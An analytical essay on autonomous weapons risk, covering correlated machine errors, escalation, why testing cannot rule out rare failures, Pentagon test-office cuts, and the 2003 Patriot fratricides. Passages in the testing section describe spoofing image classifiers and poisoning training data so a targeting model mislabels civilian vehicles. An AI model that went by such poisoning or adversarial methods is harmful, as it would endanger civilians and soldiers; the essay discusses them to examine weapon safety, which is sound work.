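If every error does the same harm no matter when it happens, the army should choose the machines because they err less often on average. Defense One's April 2015 article *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* raises the question of how people should think about self-driving cars that cut road deaths by 90% if a human driver could easily have prevented the remaining deaths. Judged by the number of lives saved, the cars are still much better. Car crashes mostly happen separately, and the thousandth crash does about as much harm as the first.

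The bad day matters more when harm grows faster than the number of errors. In the fleet example, the crews make 400 errors in 200 days, and the machines make about 100 on ordinary days. The crews would therefore be the better choice only if the 100-error day did more harm than about 300 separate errors. If harm grew with the square of the number of errors in a day, the machines would cause, on average, between eight and nine times as much harm as the crews.

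Mass fratricide is the clearest case in which harm might grow like this. An army that loses two vehicles a day to its own weapons can replace them and keep fighting. If it loses 100 in an afternoon, it may have a gap in its front line and no time to fill it, and its soldiers may refuse to go near the weapons afterwards. Scharre points out that the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, though tragic, did not change the course of the war, and that operators halted the system before it did more damage. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* says militaries have an incentive to keep people in the decision chain as a fail-safe, because fratricide could happen too fast for humans to intervene.

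The enemy can also influence when the bad day comes, which the example treats as equally likely on any date. An enemy who finds a flaw has a strong reason to save it for a major battle, whether it lets him hack the weapons or exploit their predictable behaviour to trick them. Defense One adds that a hijacker has to reproduce a remotely piloted drone's controls to fly it, whereas an autonomous weapon would carry out the attack by itself once he had changed its orders. A shared flaw is therefore more dangerous than its frequency suggests, and I know of no peacetime trial that could measure how much more.

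Scharre worries most about escalation. In the interview *What degree of human involvement should there be* (Sauer and Scharre, 2021), he says the strategic risks of autonomous weapons concern him more than the legal, ethical and political ones. His 2016 report explains how a single engagement could cause escalation. A Harpy is no use for patrols, because launching one amounts to a decision to use force, but a reusable drone could patrol a disputed border during a crisis. If it destroyed an enemy radar that its commander had not meant to attack, it might start a war even though it had identified the target correctly.

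If both sides used autonomous weapons, the weapons could respond to each other faster than people could follow. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. American regulators blamed an automated program that made an unusually large sale in 20 minutes instead of several hours, and the high-speed trading programs that reacted to it. Other researchers dispute this account. Scharre fears a similar "flash war", in which no regulator could suspend the fighting.

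The comparison with trading programs is suggestive at best. Those programs can respond to one another in fractions of a second, but a drone or missile usually needs minutes to arrive, which gives officers some chance to intervene. The comparison is more persuasive for forces that are already close together, such as two navies in a narrow strait.

After the flash crash, regulators introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too quickly. Scharre thinks a human in the loop serves the same purpose for a weapon by separating each engagement from the next. His example is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds fired at bases. The computer tracks the incoming rounds and marks off no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft. An operator then confirms each target and checks that no friendly aircraft is in the way. She adds little to the gun's aim,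 but she has a chance to stop a failure before each engagement.

### Human errors cluster too

The fleet example favours the crews by assuming that they err independently. A false intelligence report or a bad order can send many crews to the same wrong place. The strike on the school in Minab was probably a mistake of this sort, if the Pentagon's preliminary review is right. CNA (2017), an American defence research organization, reports that the US military has long struggled to make its advanced systems work together, and that this raises the risk of fratricide and civilian casualties. Crews who cannot exchange data all have the same blind spot. CNA also thinks that the problem could be worse for autonomous systems.

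Military training may reduce the diversity Scharre relies on. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that unusually safe organizations, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres, avoid errors by making people behave more consistently. Drill makes ordinary mistakes rarer, but when it is wrong for the situation, presumably everyone makes the same mistake.

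If bad intelligence made all 100 crews fail on one day in 200, they would average about 2.5 errors a day. They would then have bad days as often as the machines and make more errors on every other day, so the argument for keeping them would fail.

Scharre can reply that people further down the chain sometimes stop a shared error. On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at coordinates their operations centre had supplied for a Serbian radar. As the weapon approached, its camera showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer steered it into an empty field. The tape later showed the outline of an Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

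If a hundred crews had each received coordinates like these, they probably would not have destroyed a hundred churches. But this crew had a live picture and was steering the weapon by hand. A ship's crew launching a cruise missile over the horizon may have neither, and then would not have caught the error. One well-remembered success is also weak evidence of how often crews notice such errors. Human errors are probably less correlated than those of identical software, though I have not found a measurement of the difference.

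### Limiting the damage without a person at each shot

An army could also make the machines less alike. Suppose it bought four kinds of software, put each on 25 weapons, and each kind had its own flaw that struck on one day in 200. The average would stay at about one error a day. Bad days would come about every 50 days, but on each there would usually be 25 errors instead of 100. Two kinds would fail on the same day only about once in 18 years.

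That calculation holds only if the flaws are independent, and designers can be wrong about this. The Fukushima nuclear plant had backup generators in case an earthquake cut its power. In 2011, the earthquake that cut the power also caused a tsunami, which flooded 12 of the 13 generators. During a US Army exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, 43°C heat overheated servers and drained batteries. The heat forced down an Anduril aircraft, and a drone from another company, Theiss UAV Solutions, took about ten minutes to launch after a long recharge, according to MK.ru's *Учения в Мохаве* (2026), a Russian account of Wall Street Journal reporting. Different software would not have helped with the heat or the Starlink outage.

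Using several kinds of software also creates new ways to fail. UNIDIR warns that adding backups to a complicated system increases the number of hidden interactions and can encourage operators to take more risks. In a U.S. Navy test in July 2025, a drone boat stalled, and another from a rival manufacturer rammed it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters' *The U.S. Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) attributes the accident to software failures and human error. Officers in a fleet with four kinds of software would need to understand all four and how they interact.

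Small magazines help with a single runaway weapon, as the Harpy shows, but they wouldn't help with the fleet in the example, because each of its weapons already makes only one engagement a day. The army would do better to launch ten at a time and check the results before launching more. A shared flaw would then cause about ten errors, if somebody could tell from the results that something was wrong.

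Limits on area can work even better, because a faulty weapon cannot harm friendly troops or civilians by mistake if none are within reach. These limits also make the weapon less useful, because it cannot follow a target out of the area. Automatic defences on ships and bases stay where they are mounted, and Scharre adds that their crews can physically disable them if the software stops responding. A remote operator has to rely on that software and on a radio link.

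If the fleet's commander could halt all 100 weapons after the tenth error of the day, the bad day would produce 10 errors, and the machines would average about 0.55 a day, roughly a quarter of the crews' total. The army would then have little reason, on safety grounds, to put a person behind every shot. But the commander would have to recognize the early errors quickly, and the order to halt would have to reach the weapons. If an outage like Starlink's cut the link, weapons programmed to stop when they lose contact would do so, but those programmed to carry on would all lose their human on the loop at the same moment.

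## Why can testing not rule out the failures that matter most?

A commander could set such limits far better if she knew beforehand what would make her weapons fail. Armed forces try to find out by testing, which uncovers many faults but is much worse at showing that no serious fault remains.

### Random errors and unknown limits

Two hypothetical versions of the airfield gun make different errors. One has a noisy sensor and picks a wrong target about once in a thousand engagements, at random, in any weather. The other errs only when a slow helicopter approaches with a low sun behind it, and nobody has discovered this flaw yet.

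The commander can plan around the jittery gun by estimating how many mistakes to expect in a month and keeping it away from places where one mistake would be too many. She can't do this with the gun that fails in low sun, even if it makes fewer mistakes in total, because she doesn't know about the flaw. If she did, she would switch the gun off at dawn and dusk and have the better weapon.

According to Scharre, a complex autonomous system may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, but nobody can confirm how it will behave in all of them. He thinks people misunderstand such systems when they simply call them unpredictable. He says an operator controls an autonomous system partly by predicting what it will do, including when it will fail, and partly by correcting it when it goes wrong. If no person can step in, control depends entirely on prediction.

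### The F-22s at the date line

The F-22 is a piloted American fighter jet, not an autonomous weapon, but its computers once failed in this way. On the jet's first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22s crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Scharre takes the story from a retired general's remarks on CNN in 2007, so the details are second-hand.

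All eight jets failed at the same place, so this failure was not random. Everyone involved knew the date line existed, but the tests had not revealed how the software would react to it.

Scharre does not describe the faulty code, but a fault of this kind could arise when a program calculates speed. As an aircraft flies west across the date line, its longitude changes from about 180° west to about 180° east. A program that subtracts the last position from the current one would calculate that the jet had moved about 360 degrees in a fraction of a second. If the programmer never planned for such a number, the program may stop, and other programs that need its results may stop too.

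No amount of additional flying over the continental United States would have revealed the problem. One simulated flight across the line might have exposed it in an afternoon, but only if someone had thought to run it.

### Bugs, combinations and normal accidents

Some unforeseen failures are ordinary programming mistakes. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has cut to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most of them would presumably never matter. NASA got the errors in the space shuttle's code down to zero, but that code had only about 500,000 lines, and teams of engineers had to check it. Scharre thinks the same effort isn't feasible for programs with millions of lines.

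A system can also fail when each part works as intended, because the parts affect each other in ways nobody planned. Testers cannot check every combination. A weapon with 40 on-off settings has about 1.1 trillion combinations, and testing them all at one per second would take about 35,000 years.

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on such interactions in his book *Normal Accidents*. His theory covers systems that are both complex, meaning their parts interact in ways people can't easily foresee or understand, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Such a system will eventually have an accident its designers did not foresee, however careful they are. Perrow calls these accidents "normal", though they may be rare, because they follow from how the system is built.

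His standard example is Three Mile Island. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. The emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed as well. All of this happened within 13 seconds. Each fault was simple and preventable, but to find the accident in advance, a tester would have had to try this particular combination.

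Critics of Perrow point to what they call high-reliability organizations, such as the aircraft carrier crews that UNIDIR discusses, which run complex, tightly coupled systems for decades with few accidents. Their defenders credit constant practice, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting small problems before they grow. Critics can also object that predicting an accident "eventually" is a weak prediction, because anything with a chance above zero will happen if people wait long enough. An army needs to know whether to expect an accident in five years or five thousand.

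That complaint is fair, and Scharre himself says that nobody can accurately predict the rate of such accidents. But the carriers' record doesn't show that testing finds the dangerous combinations before a system enters service. Carrier crews launch and recover aircraft day after day and can correct their procedures when something goes wrong, whereas an army's autonomous weapons may sit in storage for years and then fight their first large battle against an enemy who is trying to confuse them.

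### Software that learns from examples

Older automatic weapons follow rules that programmers wrote, so after an accident engineers can in principle trace which rule produced the wrong shot. Newer target recognition often relies on machine learning. Engineers show a program many labelled images, and the program adjusts a very large number of internal values until its labels match theirs, without anyone writing a rule for what a tank looks like. Such a program can fail when a scene differs from the images it learned from, even if its code has no bugs.

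Maven struggled in Ukraine because its image recognition had been trained on American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require a human in the loop for most lethal engagements. After Russia invaded, the software was of little use for tracking refugee movements, and satellite images of Ukraine had to be added to its training data. Maven's users noticed that it wasn't working, but the group worries more about a program that gives a confident wrong answer in an unfamiliar place, with nothing to alert the operator.

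In a 2015 experiment that Scharre describes, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tested image-recognition programs that generally identified objects about as well as people did. The programs labelled pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Because the software is old, the result is little guide to how often current systems err. But it established that a program can give a label a high confidence score even when the picture doesn't resemble anything a person would recognize.

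Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, distinguish several properties that a single accuracy score doesn't show. Besides the robustness that the White House asks for, these include stability, meaning that a small change in input changes the output only a little. The airfield gun could be 99% accurate in trials and still switch from "helicopter" to "drone" when a few pixels change. Larwood and colleagues cite mathematical work suggesting that such instability may be inevitable in modern AI. They also call validating the limits of a system's intended conditions "very challenging and an open research question". If so, engineers don't yet know how to verify that a military system is robust.

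Large language models, which now help with military planning, have unknown limits and also make errors at random. Their designers deliberately make the output vary, so the same question can get a good answer in one test and a bad one in the next. Press reports cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation describe Anthropic's model Claude working inside the targeting system Maven during the 2026 war with Iran.

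*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) explains why engineers usually can't tell where a learned program will fail by inspecting it. Some programs are opaque in practice, because they have too many connections for anyone to follow or because a new version replaces the old one before a review is finished. Others are opaque in principle, because even their developers cannot say what the learned patterns mean. Users, like the commander who doesn't know about the low sun, may then not know which mistakes could occur or why, so they cannot restrict the weapon's use to avoid them.

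These recent works argue mainly from how the software is built, and none measures how often a particular weapon fails in new conditions. Maven's poor score in snow is more direct evidence, but it dates from 2024.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

Even a weapon that never fails in testing may have a failure rate above zero. Suppose it fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance at 5%:

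(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a weapon's failure rate is about 1 in 100. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record this long would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the army needs about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if the weapon fails once.

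At 100 trials a day, 30,000 trials take 300 days, and the makers will probably want to change the software in that time. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes military software that needs updates within days or weeks, while the vehicles carrying it last for decades. Strictly speaking, each update creates a different weapon, so the trials have to start again.

The test engagements must also be independent, and they are not when many weapons share a flaw. The fleet of 100 machines in the earlier example makes 9,000 engagements in a 90-day trial. But its shared flaw strikes all the machines on the same day, so the army gets only 90 chances to see it. If the flaw appears on one day in 200, there is a 64% chance that it never appears during the trial.

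The machines beat the crews on average only if the flaw appears on fewer than one day in 66. To show this with 95% confidence, the army would need about 200 days of testing without the flaw. The machines do meet the standard, but they have only about a 37% chance of getting through a trial that long without the flaw, so the army would probably fail to prove that they meet it.

Finally, the bound covers only the conditions that the trials sampled. If the airfield gun completes 30,000 clean trials in a desert but always fails in snow, then in a war where 1% of its engagements happen in snow, its failure rate will be about 1 in 100, a hundred times the bound. Similarly, the F-22's flight hours on the near side of the date line were not evidence that it could cross the line safely.

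### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Testers can try to sample conditions in proportion to how often the weapon will meet them, but an enemy will look for the conditions in which the weapon fails and create them on purpose. If one paint pattern in a million makes the airfield gun mistake a drone for a bird, random trials will almost certainly not find it. An enemy who does find the pattern can paint it on every drone, and the gun will fail to stop any of them.

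An enemy can hack a weapon, spoof it by sending it false data, or exploit its predictable behaviour. If the airfield gun always fires at the nearest drone, for example, the enemy can send a cheap one ahead to draw its fire. Making a weapon more predictable for its own commander can therefore make it easier to trick.

Learned software gives an enemy further ways to cause failures. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes experiments in which strips of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system classify it as a speed limit sign. An enemy might also tamper with the training images so that the finished program consistently labels a certain kind of civilian vehicle as military. Ordinary tests would probably not reveal this unless they happened to include that kind of vehicle. The group relies on other people's research here, and a road sign is much easier to tamper with than a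 secret weapon's training data.

Decoys fool soldiers as well as machines, but Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, thinks that machines are vulnerable to deception in ways that people are not, because machines lack common sense and a general frame of reference for judging faulty data. Hall, a retired Air Force colonel then working for the Joint Staff, did not oppose autonomous weapons, but he wrote that operators were finding it harder to predict how a system would perform against an enemy who adapts.

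Testers can hire people to play the enemy and attack the weapon, which is far more useful here than thousands of random trials. But if the attackers fail, the army learns only that this team did not find a way in with the time and money it had. After *n* random trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 3/*n*. They can't calculate a similar limit for an enemy who can keep looking for new ways to attack.

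### Building confidence in steps

An army can nevertheless learn a lot about a weapon by giving it freedom gradually. Suppose it installs the airfield gun at 40 bases, with a human in the loop deciding on every shot, and each gun classifies five objects a day. The army records each time the gun would have been wrong. After 150 days it has 30,000 trials in real weather and air traffic. It could then let the gun fire under supervision at bases that friendly helicopters never visit, and perhaps later at the others.

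This is a strong reply to the complaint that trials sample the wrong conditions, but it is less reassuring about rare objects. If one object in a hundred is a friendly helicopter, the 30,000 trials include only 300 of them. Even if the gun mistook none of those for drones, that would show only that its error rate for helicopters is below about 1 in 100. A commander with many helicopters might want a much lower rate.

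Restricting the mission also helps. Scharre accepts that operators may be able to manage the risks of very simple autonomous weapons if they use them only in limited, controlled settings. A commander does not have to know what makes a weapon fail if she uses it only where it has already worked. Under that rule, the F-22s would not have crossed the date line until somebody had tested a crossing. But no battle matches a trial in every respect, so she still has to guess which differences matter, and few people would have guessed that the date line did.

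Wood and Rebera have more faith in such guesses. They argue that people with good practical judgment can use opaque systems responsibly if they know enough about what the systems do. Experienced officers surely notice when a situation looks wrong, but their judgment will help least with errors like those of 2015, because a scene that confuses the software may look ordinary to a person.

The army can also monitor the weapon during use and have it stop or signal for help when conditions move outside the tested range. Larwood and colleagues suggest such warnings, along with a safety margin around the expected conditions, but caution that the edge of the tested range can be hard to detect. Sofia and colleagues add that stopping is not always safe in war, because a defensive gun could shut down during an attack, when it is needed.

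Sofia and colleagues also propose "incremental certification", in which engineers who change one part of a system re-examine only the safety arguments that depend on it. This could spare the army from repeating its 30,000 trials after every update. It will probably be hardest for learned software, because retraining can change a program's response to any image. The researchers work at fortiss, a Munich research institute that hopes to help build these tools, and even they do not expect a working demonstration of incremental certification for defence until 2027 to 2029, or validation under realistic operational conditions until 2029 to 2030.

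### The Pentagon's testing office since 2025

Gradual fielding requires people who are somewhat independent of the weapon's makers to plan the trials and read the records. In the United States, much of that independence comes from the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The armed services run their own tests, but this office sets testing policy, oversees the major programmes and publishes an annual report on them.

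In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant functions, not required by law, that slowed the delivery of weapons. The order cut the office's staff of 94 by about half. Authorized civilian posts fell more steeply, from 126 to 30.

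Senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the reorganization. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), delivered in June, found that the staff cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" and that the halt to a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) cites the auditors' figures showing that the office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. The number had previously stayed between 237 and 266 for several years. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast track that skips some of the usual steps in buying weapons. Its staff reported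 a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, which deals with jamming and false signals. Staffing had partly recovered, to 45 positions, by September 2025.

The auditors concluded that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were more likely to reach troops, but they did not identify one that had. Hegseth has openly accepted some extra risk, saying in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has a point, since soldiers can also die while waiting for a better weapon, but any flaw missed during acquisition becomes a risk to the soldiers who use the weapon.

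According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the office had also taken its annual reports off its public website by August 2026. Readers now need a Defense Department access card, although the law requires the office to publish the reports online. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That fear is reasonable, because an enemy gains a lot from knowing when a weapon fails. But most outside engineers can no longer read the reports and point out conditions that nobody has tested.

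## What went wrong with the Patriot missile system in 2003?

Armed forces sometimes take a weapon to war with a fault that testers have already found. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, tests had shown that the US Army's Patriot air defence system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that the Army had neither corrected the fault nor included it in operators' training. In the first days of the war, a Patriot battery mistook a British jet for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles shot down an American jet.

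Much of what is publicly known about the causes comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. After the war, the general in charge of Army air defence asked the laboratory to investigate. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley says the shootdowns did not surprise him.

### Nuclear-war software in a crowded sky

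A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where soldiers watch "tracks", the computer's records of objects moving through the sky. The computer classifies each track, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, so a human is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is "on the loop".

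An engineer at the main contractor once told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to start, the computer ran most of the battle. This made sense for Safeguard, because few friendly aircraft could get in the way and a missed warhead might destroy a city.

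Patriot works much lower, among friendly jets and other traffic, where it is far easier to misidentify a track. Hawley also complains that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence what the computer does next. His early studies supported the view that the automatic mode was too brittle to use against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use that mode.

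Patriot crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, because engaging a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part in each one. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army came home with great confidence in the automatic mode. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against this. After the 2003 war, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

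### The British Tornado

In 2003 the Patriot batteries were in Iraq and Kuwait to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, they had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado with a crew of two was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the pilot began to descend, the jet's flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they reflected the many types of such missile available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

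The battery sent the jet an electronic challenge, which a military aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) device is designed to answer with a code. The Tornado's device did not reply, most likely because its power supply had failed, and such a failure may not trigger a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wider view of the airspace.

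The Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. The target was a British jet, and both airmen died instantly. The board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

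The crew had followed the rules. US Central Command found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and blamed the failed identification friend or foe (IFF) system, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, including flight procedures that did not account for the Patriots' locations. Several faults had to coincide, because an encrypted IFF reply alone would have prevented the engagement.

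### The Navy F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriots was one of his top concerns, UPI (2003) reported. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, killing him as he flew back to his aircraft carrier.

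By then, the Army had tried to add a safeguard. Commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from battalion headquarters, only wanted them to prepare and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a new type that switches on its own seeker as it approaches the target. There was no missile there, but White's jet was nearby.

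The standby rule was meant to put a person back in the loop. But the switch that readied a launcher also approved the shot, so an order to ready a launcher, which sounded like a precaution, was in effect an order to fire.

Central Command gave a different account in a summary covered by The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that one battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also detected a missile and decided that it was being targeted. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command centre ordered a launch.

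The two accounts may describe the same error. According to Ding, Patriot radars working close together could create false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the same fault produced both batteries' reports, so the second did not independently confirm the first. The accounts still conflict over whether the command centre gave an order to launch or only to be ready.

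They also seem to differ about blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight, and Central Command said it would discipline nobody.

### Two wrong shots in eleven

By Hawley's count, two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war (18%) were fratricides, and they killed three people. Ding's count of three incidents in 12 engagements includes an F-16's attack on a Patriot battery, in which the Patriot did not fire.

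The other nine engagements were against ballistic missiles, which the Army had sent Patriot to stop. The Defense Science Board judged eight of them successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the nine missiles did any damage.

The 18% leaves out every friendly aircraft that the batteries saw and did not shoot at, so it is also not an error rate for all of Patriot's decisions. The Defense Science Board estimated that there could have been millions of such sightings. If there were two million, Patriot units fired wrongly in one sighting out of a million. Yet that rate was enough to make nearly a fifth of the engagements fratricides, because hostile objects were even rarer than in the valley example.

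The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war the Army fought. It recommended giving operators more control.

### Losing the authority to fire

After White's death, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for approval, so Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot units launched nothing more during the campaign, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

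The coalition therefore lost most of the benefit of a defence that had engaged all nine missiles threatening the areas it protected, because of two errors. If Iraq had fired another salvo, soldiers might have died while a battery waited for permission to fire. Comparing average error rates would leave out this loss, because it comes from how commanders react to a failure. Similar restrictions on firing were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

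The Army also added a setting called Weapon Safe, described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), an earlier article by the same psychologist. The setting replaced the standby trick and requires operators to explicitly approve each engagement. More people now oversee decisions to engage. Trainees practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is not always right.

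But the Army did not make the training much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reports, without saying how often, that incidents like those of 2003 kept happening in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. After one such test, the head of the Pentagon's testing office said that operating Patriot took more expertise than the Army's training standard provided, according to Armed Forces Journal.

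Air defences still shoot down friendly aircraft. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during fighting with Iran. All six crew members survived. The first statement, U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), did not identify the weapon or the cause, so it doesn't show whether automation played a part.

### Bad training or bad software?

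Hawley mainly blames too much trust in the system and inadequate training. Army commanders told crews that Patriot was reliable, and instructors drilled them in set procedures, though they needed practice with difficult cases. The crews also had to watch a machine that was nearly always right and step in when it wasn't, a job that people do badly. The general who asked for the investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

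He does not think the crews were mainly at fault. His team used the term "undisciplined automation" for the habit of automating everything engineers can automate and leaving the operators to supervise. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, traces the Patriot's failures further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials set the requirements first, then a contractor designs and builds the program, and soldiers try it only near the end. Ding argues that this method causes accidents by producing confusing displays, hiding problems that users would have noticed early, and making known problems too expensive to fix.

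Patriot's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed poorly in many training exercises before 2003, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. In 1991, a timing error in Patriot's software, which grew worse the longer the computer ran, let a Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

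Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference in 2003, because they would have had very little time or information to overrule the computer. The British inquiry partly contradicts him. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and waiting would probably have prevented the accident. But waiting would have been frightening, because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit their own battery. Narrower classification criteria would have spared them the choice, which supports Ding's view that the best way to prevent such accidents is through the system's design.

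Ding's example of better practice is less convincing. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the Air Force planned flights with software from its own programmers, who worked closely with the users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. Scheduling aircraft is very different from deciding whether to shoot at them, and he acknowledges that the evidence covers a single mission.

The two explanations also overlap. Ding takes much of his evidence about Patriot from Hawley, and Hawley, too, complains about an "irreversible waterfall" in military purchasing. They disagree mostly about what would help. Better training or better Patriot software would not have fixed the Tornado's IFF or supplied the radios the battery was missing.

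Hawley wants Patriot units to become more like the high-reliability organizations that Perrow's critics admire, such as aircraft carrier crews. He says the units did not meet that standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. Ding objects that researchers have often studied such organizations in operations where safety did not have to compete with fighting. A carrier crew can delay a landing if something looks wrong, but a battery under missile attack may not be able to wait.

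### The Navy's way, and the Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, is much like Patriot and can also fire by itself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army and Navy use the two systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. But in some of the 2003 incidents, according to the paper, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

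The Navy relies more on people. Several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. The Navy warned in a 1991 training manual that the IFF may be malfunctioning. Aegis crews can also switch on automatic functions separately, for example to send IFF challenges only within a chosen area. This gives them some of the influence that Hawley found missing in Patriot.

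The Aegis approach seems a better way to organize air defence, but Kahn and colleagues do not give error rates for the two systems, and Aegis crews have also made terrible mistakes. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Iran. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles about four minutes after it appeared on radar, killing all 290 people on board.

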